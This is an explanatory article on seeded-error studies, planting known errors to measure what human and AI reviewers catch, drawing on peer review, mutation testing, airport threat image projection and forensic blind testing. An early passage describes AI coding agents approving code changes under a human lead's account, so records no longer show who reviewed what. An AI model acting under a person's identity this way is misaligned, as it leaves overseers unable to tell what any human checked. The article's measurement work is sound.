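# Seeded-Error Studies: Measuring What Reviewers Catch by Planting Known Errors

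## What planted errors can show about a reviewer

A seeded-error study measures how well a reviewer checks a piece of work. A researcher puts errors into a document, a program or a set of accounts, records where they are, gives the material to the reviewer and counts how many of them the reviewer reports. Software engineers have known the idea since Harlan Mills described it in 1972. Medical journals have tried it on peer reviewers, and airports use a version of it on security staff, projecting pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage. Many of the newest studies test AI systems that review scientific papers, and at least one gave physicians messages for patients, drafted by AI and containing errors.

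People plant errors because the ordinary record of a review contains so little information. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where AI coding agents do much of the programming. The company had set GitHub, the platform that holds its code, to accept a change only after an account other than the author's had approved it. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, 263 changes entered the main program under that rule, excluding routine updates by bots. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead, and GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by Manji. Manji had decided some of the approvals that agents submitted this way and left others to the agent, but nobody kept a note of which were which. Manji lists what any person had read among the unknowns.

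A reviewer's silence doesn't show whether they read the work, since they may have read a sound change carefully and had nothing to say, or may never have opened it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies of pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which a colleague reviews) in which 64.7% received no comments.

Counting the errors that reviewers catch doesn't help much either. Naito (2026) expresses the problem in symbols in *Flow-by-Flow*. Let V be the number of items under review, p the probability that an item contains an error, and d the probability that the reviewer catches it. The institution sees Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). Suppose an office reviews 1,000 reports a year and its reviewers catch 20 errors. That count could mean that 2.5% of the reports had an error and the reviewers caught 80% of them, missing 5. It could also mean that 10% had an error and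 the reviewers caught 20% of them, missing 80.

Planting errors supplies the missing number, at least for the errors the researcher planted.

### A small example, and the terms

If a researcher puts 10 errors into a report and the reviewer flags 4 of them, the detection rate is 40%.

The 10 errors are planted errors, meaning that someone put them in the report on purpose and recorded where they are. The report may also contain natural errors, which its author made unknowingly, and nobody knows beforehand how many there are. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that a reviewer, or a group of reviewers, reports. Papers on AI usually call it recall, and medical papers call it sensitivity. An escaped error is one still in the material when the review is over. In the example, 6 planted errors and an unknown number of natural ones have escaped, and the researcher can remove only the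 6 planted ones.

Suppose the same reviewer raised nine objections. Four match the list. Two more identify natural errors that nobody had expected. The last three are false alarms, objections to passages that were correct. The detection rate is still 40%, because it includes neither the natural errors nor the false alarms.

A high catch rate doesn't show that a reviewer's objections are sound, since a reviewer who objected to every sentence would score 100%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and made 512 comments, while the same model on a lower setting caught 66 and made 704 comments. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong, and the original papers had flaws of their own, so the comments that didn't match a planted error could be mostly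 noise or mostly good criticism.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, dealt with this by also giving each AI reviewer a clean copy of every paper, without planted errors. An objection to a clean copy could still be correct, because published papers can contain mistakes of their own, so the researchers checked the objections further. The false-alarm rate was below 10% for most of the systems.

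Planted errors can help measure how many mistakes a reviewer misses. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tests an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Human annotators could judge whether each of the 316 possible mistakes it flagged was real, but those judgments couldn't show how many real mistakes it had missed. To find that out, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 copies of papers and counted how many the system flagged.

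### What people use the number for

If a reviewer catches four of ten planted errors, the 40% detection rate describes only those ten errors and that one reading. People want the rate for one of three larger purposes, each of which depends on something the count does not establish.

Most often, people plant errors to find out how good a reviewer is. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) describes a trial in which 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal, were sent the same three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Two groups received different kinds of training and a third received none. The planted errors don't need to be especially typical for a comparison like this, since everyone faces the same ones. But the score describes a reviewer's daily work only if the reviewer behaved as usual. In a trial, meaning a test on prepared material that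 reviewers know is part of a study, they may well read more carefully than usual. A live test, in which the planted errors arrive among ordinary work, removes most of that worry.

Reviewers who don't know they are being tested may still not behave as the scoring assumes. Times Higher Education printed a letter from a reviewer who had received one of the BMJ's doctored papers, containing eight errors, without knowing it was a test. The reviewer told the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. That report scores at most three out of eight, though it was perfectly adequate as advice to an editor. A detection rate counts only the errors a reviewer reports, and a reviewer who stops once the verdict is clear may report far fewer than they noticed or would have noticed.

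Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many natural errors remain. In the small example, the reviewer found 40% of the planted errors and two natural ones. If the reviewer also finds 40% of natural errors, there were five to begin with and three are left. This estimate assumes that the planted errors resemble the natural ones. If natural errors are harder to spot and the true rate for them is 20%, there were ten and eight are left, but the reviewer's answers would be the same. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, requires the planted faults to be of the same kind and complexity as the real ones, but points out that this is hard to achieve because nobody knows what the typical faults in a program are before finding them.

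The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) uses fish to explain why the catch rate for planted errors may not apply to real ones. A fisheries service can release 1,000 tagged chub into a lake and estimate the number of chub from the share of the later catch that has tags. It can't estimate the number of trout that way unless trout are as easy to catch as chub. There is some evidence that the kind of error does matter. In Litvak's study, seven errors got past every system, and in all seven Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. If real psychology papers go wrong mainly by leaving things out, the best system's score of 71 out of 100 considerably overstates how well it would do on them. Litvak says nobody knows how the mix of planted errors compares with the mix in real papers.

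The last and bluntest use of planted errors is to find out whether the reviewer read the material at all. Someone might want to know this about an approver, a person whose sign-off puts a document or code change into effect. The planted error has to be one that a reader would have noticed and objected to, because even careful readers miss subtle errors. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, came close to the ideal case. They asked 500 people aged 50 and over to sign up for a fictitious social network whose terms of service required every user to hand over a kidney. Of the 500, 417 accepted the terms, and 4 mentioned the clause when later invited in the survey to describe any concerns.

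Few people probably read that clause without forming a view on it, but some of the 83 participants who rejected the terms may have seen it and not written about it afterwards. When the error is less outlandish, it is much harder to tell whether someone who didn't mention it had read it, and common sense is a poor guide. It is better to use a calibration group of comparable people who are known to have read the same material with adequate time. An approver's silence is evidence that they didn't read the material if nearly everyone in the group reports the error, but only weak evidence if half of the group misses it. Catching an error also proves little about the rest of the review, since someone who reports a wrong figure on page 3 has shown only that they looked at page 3, or perhaps that they ran the document through an AI system.

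### Other ways of measuring review

The simplest alternative is to wait and count the errors that surface later. These are natural errors, and often harmful ones, so a record of them is valuable, especially for deciding what to plant. But it contains only the errors that came to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) faced this problem with company accounts in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, because the number of known frauds depends both on how many firms commit fraud and on how likely each fraud is to come out. They separated the two by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. These firms had to find new auditors and fell under general suspicion, which made any fraud already under way much more likely to be exposed. Comparing them with other firms, Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come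 to light in normal times. That estimate is if anything too high, since even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds. Few organisations have an event like this to study, and without one they can't tell whether a fall in the number of errors that surface reflects better work or worse checking.

A second full review finds some natural errors that the first reviewer missed, but it misses others, which inflates the first reviewer's score. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) describes American laboratories that measured their screening of cervical smears by re-examining slides they had passed as negative. Most reported that they caught well over 95% of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%. The second look caught only 30% of the missed slides when the mildest abnormality counted, and none when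 only graver ones did. If a first screener flags 80 of 100 abnormal slides and the second look finds 6 of the other 20, the laboratory knows of 86 abnormal slides and credits its screener with 80 out of 86, or 93%. Had the second look found nothing, the score would have been 100%.

A second review can work if someone also measures what it misses. Renshaw and colleagues favour a quick look before the full screening, because the abnormal slides that the full screening then finds show how much the quick look missed. In their own laboratory, correcting for those misses gave an overall rate of 85% to 88%, with individual screeners ranging from 64% to 100%. Planting errors is another way to measure a second review. Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, reports that around 1999 at least two laboratories handling Welsh smears added slides they knew to be abnormal to the pile for second review,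 to test whether the review worked.

Software often already records time spent and pages opened. These records can rule out reading, but they are much weaker evidence that someone did read. The terms of service in the kidney experiment ran to 4,741 words, which take 16 to 27 minutes to read, and the median participant had them on screen for 32 seconds. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch counted 37 people who stayed on the page for five minutes or more. Only 4 people in the whole sample mentioned the clause, so at least 33 of those 37 did not. Some of them may have been skimming or doing something else while the page was open.

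Activity records can be much more detailed than this when the reviewer is an AI system. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked short financial briefs with a tool that displayed one line of one company's accounts at a time. A server counted every lookup, and nine lookups covered every line the brief depended on. This gave a nearly perfect record of what the model opened. The experiment still needed planted wrong figures, because a reviewer can open the right line without noticing that it disagrees with the brief.

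### The steps of a study

The study by Zubeldia and colleagues is a convenient model of the whole procedure. They took 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning and made one clean copy and three altered copies of each. Nearly every altered copy carried four errors, few enough to keep it reasonably lifelike, and the errors ranged from subtle to blatant. A panel of three AI models then compared each review with the list of planted errors. A study of human reviewers goes through much the same stages:

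1. Decide whether the study is to grade reviewers, estimate the natural errors that remain or find out whether anyone read the material.
2. Choose and write the errors, and record for each one its location, the correct version and what will count as reporting it.
3. Place them in the material, in a trial or a live test, and keep a clean copy.
4. Collect the reviewers' objections and match them against the list. Check the objections that match nothing, to separate natural errors from false alarms.
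5. Take out every planted error that escaped before anyone relies on the material.
6. Calculate the detection rate and its margin of uncertainty.
7. If the study is about what remains, estimate the number of natural errors that nobody found.
8. Compare the result with published rates for similar material, or with a calibration group.

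## Choosing and writing the errors to plant

The planted errors determine what the detection rate measures. A study that plants twenty arithmetic slips measures how well a reviewer catches arithmetic slips and very little else. To cover more types of error, a researcher can list those that occur in the kind of work being reviewed, decide how much each type should count, and write several errors of each.

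These lists vary widely in length. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used four categories for papers from eight subject areas, while Litvak drew up 62 for experimental psychology alone. Researchers with a long list are less likely to overlook a type of error, but spreading 100 errors over 62 categories leaves one or two in each, too few to estimate a detection rate for any category.

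Weights matter because reviewers catch some types of error more often than others. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of planted arithmetic slips and 30% of planted omissions. With equal numbers of each, the detection rate is 60%. If four out of five errors in the reviewer's ordinary work are omissions and the rest are arithmetic slips, the detection rate for that work is 42%. The researcher can apply these weights after the study, so the planted errors don't have to follow the natural mix. It is usually better to plant enough of every type that matters, since an exact copy of the natural mix might contain only one example of a rare but serious error.

 

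Good data on how often each type of error occurs are scarce, but researchers have counted the mistakes of people learning English. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) imitated those mistakes using four common types from large collections of corrected learner writing, and kept their relative frequencies. Even so, the four types made up only 37% to 43% of the corrections in those collections.

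Most offices would have to start from a log of past corrections, and what it contains depends on who was looking. In *PROBE* (2026), ten AI models searched whole programs for bugs, and the best found 20.8% of those that the programs' maintainers had fixed. Most of the models' other findings were also real bugs, but the models tended to find local faults such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of input. A list of errors drawn from either group's log would therefore overrepresent some kinds of error.

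Weighting errors by harm avoids the need to know how often each kind occurs, but someone has to decide how harmful each kind is. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, a comparison of AI code reviewers, counted a critical bug four times as heavily as a medium one. Such weights don't transfer well to other kinds of work because, as *Counting the Bandages* points out, a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide do different amounts of harm. Frequency weights suit a study of how many natural errors remain, and harm weights suit a study of whether review prevents serious mistakes.

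### Severity, difficulty and kind

Severity is the damage an error would do if it escaped, and difficulty is how hard it is to find. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) first had an AI model contradict random sentences in scientific papers. Some of these contradictions affected a claim in the abstract, and others a minor technical detail. The researchers then mapped each paper's claims and evidence as a network and graded each contradiction by its distance from a main claim. AI reviewers caught fewer of the contradictions farther from a main claim.

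Severe errors were therefore easier to find in that study, probably because papers repeat their main claims and reviewers concentrate on them. A researcher who wants to know about severe errors that are hard to find has to write some deliberately and rate severity and difficulty separately. A useful starting point is the method in *FLAWS* (2025), which is to identify the claims a paper depends on and then write an error that undermines one of them. For a memo, that means asking what would make the recommended decision wrong.

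Mechanical slips, such as a bad sum, are quick to write and nobody can dispute the answer. Errors of judgement are closer to what an organisation pays a senior reviewer to catch, but experts may disagree about whether they are errors. Research on audit files also separates mechanical from conceptual errors. Software may already remove many of the mechanical ones. In a test database with known errors, the automated checks in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) caught every error of unit or scale, and most of the errors they missed were plausible values. If similar checks run before a person sees the draft, most of the planted errors should be plausible values too.

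Errors can also be insertions or omissions. An omission adds no odd wording, and omissions were the errors that every system in Litvak's benchmark failed on. They are harder to score fairly, because the reader needs some reason to expect the missing material, such as a heading in a standard template or a fact in an attachment.

Teo and colleagues put one contradiction in each copy, making 1,164 altered copies of 257 papers. This keeps errors from affecting one another, and it is practical when the reviewers are AI systems. With human reviewers, planting several errors per document gives far more data for each hour of reading. But finding one error may make a reviewer more suspicious, or persuade them that they can stop looking. One or two errors are probably enough for a two-page memo.

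### Five errors for a budget memo

Suppose a library service asks its director to approve a budget of £500,000 for April 2027 to March 2028, up from £480,000. A table on page 1 allocates £312,000 to staff, £96,000 to rent, £54,000 to books and £38,000 to computing. Page 2 explains the figures. The director also receives the lease and a letter confirming a £40,000 grant.

| Kind, place and severity | Correct version | Planted version | What counts as reporting it |
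|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical slip, page 1, minor | "an increase of 4.2%" | "an increase of 2.4%" | Says the percentage is wrong, or gives 4.2% |
| Contradiction, page 2 against the table, moderate | "the £54,000 for books" | "the £45,000 for books" | Says the two figures differ, whichever one the reviewer believes |
| Wrong fact, page 2 against the letter, serious | "The grant runs until March 2028." | "The grant runs until March 2029." | Gives the right date, or says the memo and the letter disagree |
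| Error of judgement, page 2, serious | "The computing budget includes a one-off purchase of £15,000, so planning for 2028–29 should start from £485,000." | "The computing budget includes a one-off purchase of £15,000. Planning for 2028–29 should start from £500,000." | Says the one-off cost should not carry over |
| Omission, page 2, serious | "The lease ends in September 2027, and we assume the rent will not change." | Sentence deleted | Says the memo ignores the end of the lease, or asks what the rent figure assumes after September |

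These errors belong in different copies of the memo. A reviewer could catch the slip, the contradiction and the error of judgement from the memo alone, but would need the attachments to catch the errors involving the grant date and the lease. A reviewer who catches only the first three may never have opened the attachments.

The last column matters because people and AI systems can object to the right passage for the wrong reason. A comment like "Please check the numbers" would not count as catching any of the five errors.

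### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The main threat to a seeded-error study is that the planted errors are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Software engineers have the most evidence on this, because they routinely use artificial faults to judge test suites, the sets of automatic checks they run on a program. A tool creates a mutant, a copy of the program with one small change, such as "less than" replaced with "less than or equal to". A test suite detects the mutant if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original program.

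*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with 38 real faults in a program developed at the European Space Agency. Across 5,000 randomly drawn test suites, the average suite caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. In seven smaller programs, where engineers had written faults by hand and tried to make them realistic, the suites caught between 6 and 34 percentage points fewer of these faults than of the mutants.

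Andrews and colleagues concluded that the handwritten faults were harder to find than real ones. The people who assembled the handwritten faults had discarded about 38% of the candidates as too easy and 18% as too hard, which would tend to make the set harder. The evidence is indirect, though, because only the space agency's program had real faults, and it was much larger than the other programs.

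In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used 357 real faults from five programs. For each fault, they took the tests developers had before discovering it and added the test that exposed it. If the expanded suite also caught more mutants, they treated the fault as coupled to those mutants. This held for 73% of the faults. Simple edits could not produce a counterpart for another 17%, mostly because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm. Suites that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults, so mutants were reasonable for ranking test suites even though they left out whole types of error.

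Later work suggests that the choice of edits matters. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. AI models can write more varied changes than fixed rules. According to the survey of earlier work in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), AI-written mutants resemble real faults more closely than rule-based ones do, but more of them duplicate one another or fail to compile.

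All of this concerns tests that run the program. A reader looks at the text, where a swapped symbol may stand out even though its appearance doesn't affect a test. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) examined this by having 12 AI models review hardware code, which describes how a digital circuit behaves, without running it. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a mutant with one small change, and a faulty version that was an AI code generator's failed attempt at correct code.

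The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 mutants. Anyone relying on the mutants would have expected about a third as many missed bugs, even though the detection rates, 94% and 98%, look similar. The models wrongly rejected correct versions at about the same rate in both conditions, 22% and 21%. Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, whereas an AI-written bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. If so, the problem should be at least as relevant to AI-drafted prose, but the circuit results don't establish how large the gap would be for memos.

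Kumar and colleagues found a much larger gap, but it is less informative. Their best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bugs found with the share of objections that were correct. But the changes containing planted bugs had a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for those containing real bugs. The researchers also inferred where the real bugs were from whatever the fix changed, which could include reformatting. Length and scoring could account for much of the gap. Mahmud's comparison is more convincing because both kinds of bug appeared in the same designs.

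Handwritten faults were harder to detect than real ones in one study, and mutants were easier in another, so there is no standard correction to apply. The best remedy is to plant errors that really happened. Just and colleagues did this with software by taking a corrected program and putting the original fault back. An office could recreate a mistake from last year's memo in this year's or, for a study of AI drafts, collect mistakes from the AI system's earlier drafts. This method still favours errors that somebody eventually caught.

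A researcher who writes new errors can at least check them against a sample of natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) did this for multiplication. The researchers took 100 calculations that a model had got wrong, went back to the step before each mistake, and had their program generate 10,000 wrong steps there. These included nearly all of the model's own mistakes. For a memo, a researcher can collect some past errors and see how many have a close match in the planted set. This makes it easy to spot kinds of error that are missing from the set, though a planted error of the same kind as a natural one may not be equally hard to catch.

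### Errors that give themselves away

Planting an error can leave traces that make it easy to find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had people rate airport test images for traces such as a weapon that seemed to float or pass through a shoe. Such traces appeared in 24% of the images, and in 45% of those where the weapon lay among loose items in a tray. Raters also tended to judge the threat easier to recognise when the scene looked unrealistic.

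Planted errors in text can also look out of place. When Teo and colleagues had people rate 50 of their contradictions, 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) warns of sudden changes of style in code with planted flaws. Revision histories, file names and comments can also reveal the errors, and Mahmud removed comments that hinted at them. One simple check is to show someone a mixture of altered and untouched paragraphs and ask which ones an editor has changed. If they do better than guessing, the altered ones need rewriting.

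Edits also create contradictions elsewhere in the document. Suppose the researcher changes the rent in the library's table from £96,000 to £90,000. The column no longer adds up to £500,000, and a reviewer who checks the sum will report that the total is wrong without noticing the rent. The researcher can carry the change through, making the total £494,000 and the increase 2.9%, so that a reviewer can catch the error only by checking the lease. Or the researcher can leave the contradiction in place and record in the answer key that reporting the wrong total counts as a catch. Either is fine, but the error is much harder to catch when the change is carried through.

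Some errors are too easy to catch. AI models caught nearly everything in Litvak's first set, which made it useless for comparing them. For the same reason, *Fault-Based Testing* excludes mutants that fail almost every test. An easy error is still useful for checking whether someone read the document at all.

### Testing the set before the study

Researchers should search for natural errors before planting any. The example in the textbook chapter was a short program that one author ran regularly and believed to be correct, but a real fault was discovered in it during the writing. Skipping this search can make good reviewers look bad. *Beyond Single Bugs* assumed that its original code was clean, so when a model found a genuine flaw in it, the finding was counted as a false alarm.

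Next, an expert who did not write the planted errors should compare the altered and correct versions and confirm that each change is a mistake. In Mahmud's audit, six of the original 120 "faulty" designs turned out to have no fault in their logic and had failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models had supposedly missed. Errors written by AI need the same check. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) lists edits that leave the program unchanged among the technique's common failures.

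Finally, a few people similar to the intended reviewers should read the material with plenty of time, and then stay out of the main study. If five readers all miss an error, the true detection rate could still be as high as 45%, using a 95% confidence limit, so that result alone doesn't justify dropping it. It helps to show them the passage afterwards. If they agree at once that it is wrong, the error is hard but fair. If they still can't see the problem or argue that the memo is right, the researcher should rewrite or remove the error. The researcher should also record each error dropped at this stage and the reason, because discarding the easy ones, as the compilers of the handwritten faults did, changes what the final detection rate means.

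## Placing the errors in a trial or in live work

Once the errors are ready, the researcher must decide whether to test reviewers in a trial or in live work. A trial is much easier to run. The library's director could read the altered budget memo in a meeting room, knowing it was an exercise, and no real budget would depend on the answer.

A live test comes closer to ordinary reading than a trial does, because the error is planted in real work. For example, a director might receive a real memo with a wrong grant date among the week's other papers. However, the wrong date could end up in a real budget, and the director may resent being tricked.

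The setting can greatly affect how many errors reviewers miss. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, used the same breast X-rays in live work and in a laboratory trial. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Each case went to one radiologist, and the group missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers on average. Each cancer missed in live work was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

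Someone who had run only the trial would have expected radiologists to miss 6 of the 50 cancers in their daily work, but they missed 15.

### Threat image projection

Airports run the largest live tests of this kind. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds pictures of weapons to pictures of passengers' bags while security staff, called screeners, are at work. It goes as follows:

1. The machine picks a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb and adds it to the image of a real bag. Airports do this to between 1% and 4% of bags.
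2. The screener examines the image and presses a button if the bag seems to contain something prohibited.
3. A message immediately shows whether the machine had added an image.
4. If it had, the added image disappears and the screener examines the same bag again. If it hadn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives.
5. The machine records a hit or a miss.

A screener who doesn't respond in time also gets a message (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). In the version that American airports began installing in 2000, a miss also stopped the conveyor belt, and the screener had to search the bag (Route Fifty, *Is that a gun or just a security test?*).

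Screeners know the system is monitoring them, but not which bags it will use. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) calls for a minimum and a maximum share of projected images, and for a stock of images that grows and changes so that screeners don't recognise them. The detailed requirements are in a secret annex.

The scores are somewhat related to how well screeners catch real weapons. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied 1.2 million projected images at a European airport. It took about 100 images to score one screener with even modest reliability. The airport also recruited people to try to carry real prohibited items through security in covert tests. Screeners who did better on projected images tended to do better in these tests, but the screeners caught only 79% of the covert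 items, a lower rate than for projected images. The scores were therefore more useful for comparing screeners than for predicting how many weapons would get through.

One reason may be that some projected images look wrong. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* warns that screeners might learn to look for those flaws instead of weapons. Buser and colleagues mention another danger. A screener who reports something suspicious and learns that the machine didn't put it there may assume the bag is safe. This could easily happen with documents. If the director queries the rent and hears that it isn't one of the planted errors, the director may drop a valid objection. The answer should be something like "That isn't part of the test, so please follow it up as usual."

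A bigger difference is that a projected weapon exists only on the screen and disappears when the test ends, while a wrong figure in a memo can spread. The director might forward the memo to a trustee or copy the figure into a spreadsheet before anyone can correct it.

### Test samples in laboratories

Laboratories test their analysts with samples whose contents someone else knows. In a declared test, the analysts know that the sample is a test, much as in a trial, while in a blind test it looks like an ordinary case. Accredited forensic laboratories have to test their examiners regularly, but most rely entirely on declared tests, according to *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (2020). Blind tests are more common in medical and drug testing. Blind tests can cover everything a laboratory does with a case, including the steps before and after the analysis.

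*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the first few years of blind testing at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which has used blind tests since 2015. A separate quality division prepared the samples and submitted 973 of them by 2018. Analysts completed 901 and identified only 51 as tests. Some analysts may have had suspicions and kept quiet, so it is worth asking reviewers at the end of a live test whether they suspected anything, and calculating the detection rate with and without the cases they suspected.

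*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* credits part of this to Houston's case managers, who handle communication between the analysts and the people requesting the tests. Without them, an analyst with a question could call the detective and learn that there was no crime. Similarly, in an office where the director usually phones the author of a memo with questions, the author has to know about the test and have an answer ready.

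The Houston samples were invented cases, whereas threat image projection alters a real one. Inventing the whole case is safer because no real decision depends on it. Some airport systems also do this by showing complete stored images of bags. Buser and colleagues point out that staff can then discard unrealistic images in advance and include harmless bags to measure false alarms. An invented expense claim or invoice could work the same way, but a director who knows how many libraries there are would recognize an invented annual budget as fake.

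Even invented cases take a lot of organising. ANZPAA's *Double Blind System Testing*, a framework from the policing advisory agency for Australia and New Zealand, recommends blind tests for estimating error rates in real casework but notes that they are hard to arrange. For most offices, it is sensible to start with a trial and run a live test afterwards if the trial result seems implausibly good.

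### Rare errors are easier to miss

The laboratory and clinic conditions in the breast X-ray study differed in two ways. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and half of the cases showed cancer. In the clinic, only about 1% of cases showed cancer, even with the added ones. Evans and colleagues attributed most of the difference in results to the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

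In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. They asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that imitated X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did, roughly the fourfold increase that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites. They could look for as long as they liked, but they tended to give up sooner when tools were rare.

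Experience doesn't remove the effect. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found it among airport screeners who examined images for an hour in a laboratory, and it probably explains much of the radiologists' results. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain their result, because radiologists should try harder for patients they believe to be real. That is reasonable, though a laboratory session also frees people from the rest of the day's work. For a planted-error study, the exact cause matters less than the size of the gap, because reviewers in an ordinary trial both know they are in one and see far more errors than usual.

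How often each kind of error appears may matter, as well as the total number of errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A director who corrects sums every week and sees a wrong grant date once in five years may be much worse at noticing the wrong date, even if both errors are equally plain on the page. But all of these experiments used pictures, and the effect could be larger or smaller for documents.

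### Planting changes what people notice

If errors are easy to miss when they are rare, planting more of them should make reviewers better at finding them. Airports use projected images partly to produce this effect, but it makes ordinary vigilance harder for researchers to measure.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for a T or an O. In one experiment, 20% of the screens originally contained a target. The researchers then mixed in extra screens that always contained one, and after each extra screen they told the students where the target was. The additions raised the share of screens with a target to 40%. Detection on the original screens rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

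The improvement depended on what the researchers had added. In another experiment, some students saw extra screens with only one of the two letters, and they got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking suggested this was due to where they looked first. Students started with shapes resembling the letter that the extra screens usually contained, but they didn't examine more of the screen overall.

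If documents work the same way, repeatedly planting arithmetic slips will teach reviewers to check the arithmetic. The detection rate will go up, but reviewers will overlook missing lease dates as often as before. Varying the kinds of planted error would help.

Withholding feedback might not help much. Becker and colleagues concluded from a further experiment that people improved because targets seemed more common, and that feedback alone couldn't explain the improvement. It is also unclear how useful the improvement is. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets in earlier work also raised false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases improved detection no more than having two people screen every case.

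A researcher who wants to measure ordinary behaviour should plant errors sparingly. Suppose an approver signs 40 documents a month and 1 in 50 contains a serious natural error, or about ten a year. Planting one error a month would more than double the number of serious errors, though they would still be in fewer than 5% of documents. Planting one a week would raise that share to about 13%, which the approver would surely notice.

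Evans and colleagues kept the cancer rate low by spreading their cases across the whole practice. The added cases raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, a change they thought was too small to affect the result. But each radiologist saw only about eight of the added cases, so the results give little information about any individual radiologist.

Comparing the catch rates for errors planted early and late in the study is also useful. If reviewers catch 40% in the first two months and 70% in the last two, and the errors are equally hard to spot, the planting has probably changed how they read. The early figure is then the better estimate of ordinary review, even though it is based on fewer errors.

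### Consent and the Linux dispute

A live test can go badly when the reviewers have not agreed to it, as a dispute in 2021 showed. Researchers had sent flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without asking them first, to see whether review would catch the flaws. The researchers said they had kept the flawed patches out of the finished code, but the maintainers were still angry that they had given their time to an experiment without knowing it. They also no longer trusted other contributions from the same university and had to re-examine them. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

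Removing the errors in time would not have settled that complaint. The maintainers objected to the deception as well as to the risk.

Asking permission doesn't have to spoil a live test. All 14 radiologists in the breast X-ray study had given written consent, and none reported recognising an added case in the clinic. The usual solution is a general notice that doesn't give exact dates. The library could tell its managers: "Between January and June, we will deliberately put errors in a few of the documents you receive, and we will remove them before anything takes effect." The notice should also explain who will see the results and whether they can affect anyone's job.

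A notice may make people more careful for a while. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall. Waiting a few weeks before planting the first error should reduce this effect. The effect matters less if the organisation plans to test permanently, as airports do, because the notice then becomes part of ordinary working conditions.

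The person who wrote the document also needs to agree to the planted errors. Otherwise the director may spend a month thinking that the finance officer was careless in copying a date from a letter.

### Getting the errors out again

In a live test, the researcher must complete a register of the planted errors and their scoring rules before the document goes out. The researcher then seals the register, for example by saving a dated copy that nobody can edit, so that no one can change the scoring rules after seeing the answers. Reviewers must not have access to the register, but at least two other people should, in case one is away on the day.

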